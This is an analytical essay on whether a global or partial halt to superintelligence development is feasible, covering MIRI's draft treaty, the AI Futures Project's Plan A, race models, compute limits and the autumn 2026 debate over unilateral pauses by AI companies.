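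AI experts disagree widely about the risk. According to Axios, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If governments' advisers are similarly divided, a government that listens to people like LeCun could go ahead with AI development even if the others were terrified.

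An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a proof that the chance of a mistaken action approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that nobody can mistake it for a good one. In that case, the number of agents makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect rely on this exception when they say that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. The current range of expert opinion suggests that the danger is far from that obvious.

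The model also assumes that governments make independent errors. Governments read many of the same reports, so their errors will overlap, and if they all made exactly the same mistake, any number of them would be no more likely to go wrong than one. However, Bostrom and colleagues note that a general bias towards optimism could make even a single agent likely to act.

A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, points out that the argument depends on everyone acting for the common good. Developers who would keep much of the benefit but share the danger with everyone might go ahead even if they estimated the risk accurately, so self-interest makes the problem worse than the curse alone. Mistaken optimism would be the main worry only if the developers were practically certain to die too.

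The post itself raises the objection that unilateral action has often been good for the world, citing Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. But the post accepts that particular caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology. Its examples are also poor guides to a decision that could kill everyone, because a society can benefit from failed experiments only if it survives them.

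A single city could probably afford to spray sulphates, but Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks a city would be very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objected, because international negotiations and norms already restrain such projects. He expects the curse to be strongest where such protections are missing, especially for new technologies with a small chance of an extreme disaster, and names future AI as an example.

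A treaty is one way to supply the missing protection. American microbiologists made a similar agreement in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. But that pause lasted months, and the scientists knew a conference was coming. A halt to AI would require rival governments to wait for years without knowing when they could resume.

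A halt that requires everyone to agree may never begin. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, the most sceptical government decides whether it does. If ten governments each had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten did. A halt could start without unanimity, but some actors would then be outside it.

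### Outsiders without the means

Most countries that stayed outside a halt would add almost nothing to R. The unilateralist's curse applies only to agents who can each take the step in question, and a government without chips or researchers can't build superintelligence, however much it overestimates the benefits, so its b is close to zero. It isn't a weak link either, because it has no work on superintelligence to halt.

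These calculations should therefore count only capable outsiders, and a coalition can keep their number small. MIRI's researchers think that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. A coalition could also sanction or sabotage a forbidden project. Its members can then act on the weakest link, much as neighbours can repair a dike whose owner refuses to. This is an important difference from the simplest weakest-link model, and it is why MIRI thinks a halt can work without universal membership.

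Those left out may not lack the means forever. The same researchers warn that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though they expect this to take many years for a country with few chips. A later MIRI post, from December 2025, suggests that "catch-up" algorithmic progress might be as fast as 60× a year. If the compute needed to match an existing model fell at that rate, a training run that now takes 60,000 chips would take 1,000 after one year and about 17 after two.

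Copying an existing system is easier than building the first one, though, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence for outsiders to copy. A halt would also leave them without new frontier models to learn from. Outsiders might therefore match today's best systems long before they could end the halt by building a superintelligence, so the danger of misuse would probably spread first.

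## Whose agreement a halt would need

A halt needs an actor's consent only if that actor could build superintelligence and nobody else could stop it, either by withholding the chips it needs or by passing and enforcing a law. At present, a halt needs the consent of the governments of the United States and China, and probably of a few governments that host the chip industry. As long as training a superintelligence takes a great many chips, these governments could together stop nearly everyone else by law or by cutting off their chips.

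### The companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their competitors have the chips, the staff and the best models, so if a halt left them out, they would be the most likely to build superintelligence. Their consent would help, but a government doesn't need it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project has proposed a US-China slowdown, gives an example in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation, but then used an export-control order to stop the deployment of Anthropic's model Claude because it worried that people could get around the model's safeguards.

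Stopping one release is easier than stopping an industry's research for decades. The United States can bind its companies, but the president cannot do it alone. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American laboratories and data centres are private property, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that the courts would hear constitutional claims. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also cite the 1998 act in which Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms.

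Companies have more trouble binding one another. By September 2026, several companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

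The plaintiffs were using "agreement" very loosely, since supporting a slowdown in public doesn't commit a company to anything. But if a court accepted their argument, an actual promise among competitors to stop would presumably be even riskier. An antitrust waiver would probably be hard to get. According to *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

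A government order would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't colluding. President Trump showed little interest in giving one. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States competitive with China, Reuters reported. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

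### Washington and Beijing

No one can impose a halt on the United States or China, so both would have to agree to one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, they thought the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates show who would be in a position to try to build superintelligence, though matching today's models is still far short of that.

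Controlling inputs only partly works against China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but China has a growing chip industry, and smugglers bring in more chips. Kokotajlo thinks the export controls have probably made a deal less likely. One reason is that, because of the smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. If it wanted a deal and told the truth about its chips, it could still be unable to convince the US government.

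The US and Chinese governments talked about AI in 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at a White House summit in September, while Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the countries' talks as their first AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up the channel and, according to the White House, to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This agreement about vocabulary is unhelpful for anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence, because the term would then cover all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

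They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence but did not reach a definition of it, and that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

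The most specific commitment came out a day later, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained this commitment, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if Bessent's account is right, a country could keep the promise while building superintelligence as fast as it can.

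Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure channels between officials, and reaches binding limits only later. By that standard, the 2026 talks were still an early step, though nobody had yet agreed to stop anything.

### Chipmakers and their hosts

The chip companies matter mainly because of whom they could supply. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures, think the supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. A firm left out of a halt could equip somebody who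 would train a dangerous system, even though the firm might never train one itself.

Their home governments can bind them, but commentators disagree about whether those governments would need persuading. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, says the factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that the two powers could simply tell them to sell only to licensed customers. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have leverage and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees, exemptions and profits.

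Friedman has the stronger argument. A country that can interrupt the world's supply of advanced chips has leverage, and its government would be foolish to cooperate without getting something in return. But a government that bargains may still agree, and the United States and China together could probably meet its terms.

Taiwan poses an extra difficulty because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan could similarly comply with a halt without signing the agreement.

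### Other states, open-weight developers and small groups

A state with money and engineers but no chip industry might reach today's AI frontier within a few years if it could keep buying chips. If suppliers refused to sell, it would probably stay far behind whether or not it agreed to halt, unless it already had a large stockpile.

Developers of open-weight models are companies, so their governments can forbid them to publish new weights. China might be reluctant to do so, because it is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world, according to Roytburg. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these already have public weights, and MIRI's draft would limit how much further anyone may train them.

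There are too many small groups to ask each one to agree to a halt. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, had eight million users in April 2025. But a small group with no access to a data centre can't do much at present, because the shortage of chips limits it whether or not it agrees. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take a week to perform 10²² training operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take two centuries.

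New ideas are harder to control because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a search for a different route to machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. A state that outlawed such research might never find out it was happening.

### Governments that don't exist yet

An eighty-year halt would need the cooperation of leaders who haven't been born, and today's governments can bind them only loosely. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no end date, but it lets any party withdraw on twelve months' notice. The United States would need the Senate's approval to ratify it, which makes the treaty harder to enter but gives it more standing than one president's promise. Friedman wants any agreement to rest on domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership.

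Governments have more influence over the equipment their successors inherit. Under the draft, a party would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures they left out, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. A future president could still try to race, but would first have to rebuild the hardware.

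### Two proposed agreements

MIRI's draft treaty is the more restrictive of the two best-developed proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others, and a technical body under the council would run the monitoring. The draft sets four main numerical limits, with clusters measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip:

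| Activity | Limit in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10²² operations |
| Chip clusters that must be in monitored facilities | Above 16 H100e |

The parties would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. They would restrict research into more capable AI, faster AI chips, and training spread across many small sites. Suppliers would normally refuse to sell countries outside the coalition AI chips or the machines that make them, though those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Countries that joined could own chips and use them for permitted purposes, which is the treaty's main incentive for reluctant governments.

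Plan A, which Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026 as part of the scenario *AI 2040*, is a slowdown. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put nearly all of them in sites that both could audit. Their companies would keep training better models, up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the scenario, the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator.

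Accounts of the plan differ on how much the rest of the world matters. Alexander describes other countries as observers with hardly any vote. They would follow the rules and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but he says their joining "isn't strictly necessary" because none could do much with AI alone. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal can't stay bilateral for long, because other countries will also build AI and they host large parts of the chip supply chain. He expects the two powers to consult others from the start and to bring most major countries into a "Consortium" within a year or two. Kokotajlo's account is more plausible, at least for the countries that make the chips.

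Both proposals therefore need the same two governments to agree first. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that something like its proposal happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That is far above the 1% used earlier to illustrate a halt that everyone obeys, partly because Plan A ends with somebody building superintelligence.

### Whether the two powers could settle the terms

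Friedman's central objection is that a shared danger doesn't settle how rivals should divide power. Plan A gives China access to American methods and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing and might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Plan A, which lets China catch up by design, is also hard to reconcile with the position of Anthropic, one of the companies Washington would have to bind. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

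A simple bargaining model shows how much the fear of catastrophe could help. Suppose that whoever wins the race gets everything superintelligence is worth, that the United States would win with probability w, and that the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. A deal avoids the catastrophe and gives the United States a share s of the benefits. The United States gains from the deal if

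s > (1 − d)w

and China gains if

1 − s > (1 − d)(1 − w)

Both sides do better than they would by racing if the American share is between (1 − d)w and (1 − d)w + d. The width of that range is d, the probability of catastrophe. If w is 70% and d is 10%, the range is 63% to 73%. If d is zero, there is nothing to gain from a deal.

That assumes both governments agree on who would win. If each puts its own chances at 70%, each demands a share of at least 63%, and no division can satisfy both. A deal becomes possible only if both put the risk of catastrophe above about 29%. A government's confidence in winning can therefore block a halt even if it accepts that the danger is real.

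Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He expects them to become more interested in a deal if they conclude that they can't catch up, and he thinks the United States may be harder to persuade because it is ahead. The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will come to see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more.

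Real negotiators also can't hand over 65% of a technological lead. They have to trade inspections, chips and access to research, and each side must trust the other to keep delivering after the balance of power has changed. Friedman is right that monitoring can't supply that trust, because revealing a violation doesn't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement that no longer suits it.

Governments would also have to keep bargaining after they signed. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that governments won't make their economies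 vulnerable to a rival until they know how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replies that open research and case-by-case haggling would still be better than the present race, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so if its members deadlock, the existing limits stay in force. That suits a halt, which requires fewer new decisions than a ceiling that keeps rising. But surprise inspections of suspected sites also require consensus. If American intelligence found a suspicious data centre in China, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could likewise veto an inspection of its own sites. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but the formal inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat.

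### Coercing those who refuse

Under MIRI's draft, a country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and targets, could not annex territory or change the regime, and would face a review by the Executive Council afterwards. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

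The country under attack would have made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons, or an ally that did, a strike on a data centre could start a far larger war. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. The cyberweapon Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Nobody could expect measures like these to work against the United States or China, so both have to consent.

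Uncertain evidence makes force more dangerous. In a comment on *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the post's author notes that radar can show whether a country has launched its missiles, whereas warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. The comment concerns Plan A, under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down, but the problem also applies to attacks on outsiders. Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorised training above its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids disputes about motives, but a coalition could bomb a data centre that was training something harmless.

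The estimate of p(doom) may not include the harm that coercion could cause. Suppose an outsider has an 18% chance of building superintelligence, which would be catastrophic half the time. If threats cut the 18% to 3%, they lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 9% to 1.5%. If the threats also create a 5% chance of nuclear war, the estimate leaves that out, because AI would not have caused the war. Someone could truthfully say that coercion had brought p(doom) close to zero while omitting most of what people would want to know before agreeing to it.

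Enforcement inside the member countries carries a different danger, which is that governments could abuse their surveillance powers. MIRI's draft allows the United States and China to interview AI researchers, monitor where former researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think that narrow legal powers and international oversight would limit abuse. The critical post on Plan A is more concerned with the privacy of ordinary users. Its author calculates that the plan's privacy guarantees would cover only a small fraction of the world's AI computing, so governments could read most of what people asked their AI systems. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

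Another commenter doubted that such protections would last, because governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the privacy, and would usually prefer it. This is a serious objection to any halt that relies on a few powerful states to control everyone else. If permanent tyranny counts as doom, enforcing a halt could bring back some of the risk that the halt removes.

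### How the list grows

Chip controls can replace consent only while dangerous AI takes a lot of chips to train, and the number keeps falling. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it will need C₀/gᵗ operations after t years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁴ after

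t = ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

which would bring it down to the level at which MIRI's draft bans training outright. After another 2.6 years it would need 10²², and the draft doesn't monitor training below that.

According to Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 performs about 10²² training operations in just under four months. To finish in that time, a developer needs 10,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, 100 for 10²⁴ and one for 10²². The chips would cost roughly $310 million, $3 million and $31,000 respectively at 2025 prices. The table shows how soon each reduction would arrive at three rates of progress. The threefold rate is an older estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and the lowest rate is a guess at what might continue under a research ban.

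| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 100 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5× | 11 | 23 |

At the first stage, a halt would need the agreement of large companies and states. When 100 chips are enough, it would also need the agreement of universities, medium-sized firms and well-funded criminals. When one chip is enough, no government could even list everyone who would have to agree. The dates are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take and progress can't continue at a constant rate forever. It is much less doubtful that the number of chips needed will fall and that more people will therefore have to agree.

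Chip limits may already be weaker than they look. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind them. A government that based its limits on those estimates would probably set them too high.

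But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A cap on training would therefore slow the search for better methods as well as their use. MIRI's research ban would slow the search further by cutting off funding and publication. The ban would mainly affect a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most of these people want legal, paid work, so a ban could work without catching every offender.

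Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Its companies would publish their training methods, but not their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their safety and competitors could catch up. This would spread power more widely, but it would also show every outsider how to train AI with fewer chips. Alexander accepts that no deal of this kind could survive once academic hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI, and he thinks stopping algorithmic progress completely might take authoritarian measures. Plan A therefore aims to be finished within a decade or two.

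A permanent or very long halt can't rely on ending before better methods make its compute limits too loose. MIRI's draft lets the technical body lower the limits as methods improve, but an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either power can block approval. Lower limits would also bring ordinary people's computers under supervision, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The parties would have to hold algorithmic progress below 6% a year to keep the compute needed for a given capability from falling more than a hundredfold in eighty years.

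## What happens when only some developers stop

If only some developers stop, a catastrophe can become less likely or more likely. A developer that stops won't build a dangerous system or produce advances for others to copy. But the developers most willing to stop are probably the ones most worried about the danger, so those that continue may be less careful.

Suppose two careful developers and two careless ones are all equally likely to build the first superintelligence. A careful developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 50% chance, though both numbers are invented. Suppose too that only the first system affects the risk, because it either kills everyone or stops anyone from building a dangerous one later. While all four compete, the risk is 35%, the average of the two. If the careful pair stop and nothing else changes, the risk rises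 to 50%, because a careless developer will be first.

But the careless pair may have relied on the careful pair's methods, and might take two years longer without them. If safety research cuts the risk by a quarter each year, that delay lowers the risk from 50% to 28% (50% × 0.75²). Under these assumptions, the partial halt does more good than harm if it delays the careless pair by at least 15 months.

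The first system might not settle the matter, though. If everyone still in the race eventually builds a superintelligence and each system is a separate danger, the risks multiply across builders and the results are different:

| | First system settles the matter | Every system is a separate danger |
|---|---|---|
| All four continue | 35% | 84% |
| Careful pair stop, careless pair not slowed | 50% | 75% |
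| Careful pair stop, careless pair two years slower | 28% | 48% |

In the right-hand column, the partial halt helps even if it doesn't slow the remaining developers, because even a careful developer adds some danger. People who want careful developers to stay in the race and win are therefore relying on a safe superintelligence to protect the world from dangerous superintelligences.

### How competition makes developers careless

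The example assumes that each developer's carefulness is fixed, but a developer may cut corners because rivals are close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

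A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it on average. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

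s = μ/(en)

or total safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both lower s. The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 4 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
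| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

In these figures, going from four teams to two never raises the risk, so a partial halt looks attractive. But cutting the number of teams can raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from four teams to two raises the risk from 3.1% to 4.7%.

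The risk also depends on which teams stop. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Capabilities are drawn uniformly at random, so the gap between the third and fourth teams follows the same distribution as the gap between the first and second. So if the best two of four teams left the race, the risk at e = 1 would stay at 61%, but if two teams chosen at random left, it would fall to 42%. A halt by today's leading companies would be closer to the best two teams leaving.

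The model leaves out much of what people disagree about. All the teams have the same enmity and attitude to risk, so none is careless by nature. Safety doesn't improve with time, so there is nothing to gain from delay. Teams can't copy one another or decide to stop, and only the first AI counts. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity. They also suggest that teams could merge, or agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow.

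### Whether rivals would slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over time. Three laboratories divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. Going slower lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all choose the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

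These numbers are illustrative, and several come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. When only one of the three laboratories adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partially, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction it would get if all three adopted it. Gan attributes 44% to 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to competition for commercial leadership, depending on how dangerous the race is at full speed. That competition continues among the others if one laboratory drops out. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

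There is a little experimental evidence on how people respond to a rival's caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants considered their opponent's earlier choices when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behaved the same way, a pause by the leader might help in two ways, since rivals could respond with caution of their own and would have less ground to make up. But a leader that paused for long enough would eventually fall behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake. Governments may be no easier to influence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind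 a rival.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is somewhat more hopeful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that people too readily assume AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and leading the world afterwards may not be worth that.

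Putting values on the outcomes shows how much trust this takes. Let the country value a future that it leads at 1, a shared future at 0.75, one that its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. The expected values are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The country does best by doing what its rival does, so it should wait if it thinks the chance that the rival will wait is above 46%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Expectations can be self-fulfilling in such a game. A government that announces its rival is certain to rush gives the rival a reason to rush, while a credible sign of restraint can give it a reason to wait.

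Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is so favourable, since a government that saw no danger would rush whatever its rival did.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who took the danger from AI seriously disagreed about whether a worried company should stop on its own. The debate began on 31 October, when Alexander (2026) criticised a policy he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" in *Against SURA*. As he describes it, the policy requires safety-minded companies to stop even if they expect others to keep racing. It also calls for their employees, including those who work on alignment, to resign, and for worried countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect their rivals to continue.

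Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. If nobody can get one in time, he wants the safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest other developer lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence, then release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned just before the others caught up. He calls this fallback Plan C and the global pause Plan A, a term he uses more broadly than the AI Futures Project does for its own proposal. He objects that stopping unilaterally would give up the chance to carry out Plan C while improving the chance of a global pause very slightly, if at all.

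Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that the world may well have to rely on the fallback, and considers this Alexander's best point, but he doubts that people have to choose between the two plans. He thinks most of the disputed actions help both to different degrees, and that a reasonable amount of unilateral stopping would probably help even the fallback. For example, an employee who resigns and explains why can raise the alarm in public without preventing the remaining companies from cooperating later.

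This argument seems right about individual resignations but less convincing about companies. A company can keep its lead after losing a few researchers, but if it stops for good, it loses the lead it could have used to work on alignment. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of the policy could harm the fallback, so much of the disagreement is about how far people would take the policy.

On the same day, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this did not influence its views. Decker argues that a company can afford precautions, such as closer monitoring or delaying a risky step, only if it has a lead and some market power. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path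 to killing everyone for at least three years. If so, there is less reason to stop immediately, but also more time to seek a wider agreement.

Irving (3 November 2026) objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale research into new capabilities. It resumes if this doesn't lead others to pause. Meanwhile, it moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. A company can define such a pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can adapt the definition later if others join.

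Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more moral argument in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). He compares the fallback with the plans of people who openly want America to dominate AI, since supporters of both believe that they are the good side and should therefore build powerful AI first. He thinks the AI world around San Francisco has turned from large coalitions to small ones, and he wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

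Every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and if they all adopt the fallback, they will all race until the last moment. Carlsmith notes that a lead may not give a company much time if everyone is racing, even if they all intend to use it for safety. Racing for a lead can also concentrate power, while a company that drops out adds little to that danger.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used to answer Buterin. Alexander would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks countries should try very hard to avoid war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. On 3 December, Pace offered a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is building its own army to do so first,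 arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too.

The right analogy depends on how much safer the careful company's system would be. The comparison with disarmament would be fair if careful developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and careless ones 50%. In Carlsmith's example the figures are 50% and 60%, but Ukraine's army doesn't have a 50% chance of destroying Ukraine. If we use Carlsmith's figures in the example of the four developers, where the first system built determines the outcome, and the careful pair stops, delaying the careless pair by less than four months would be enough to lower the overall risk.

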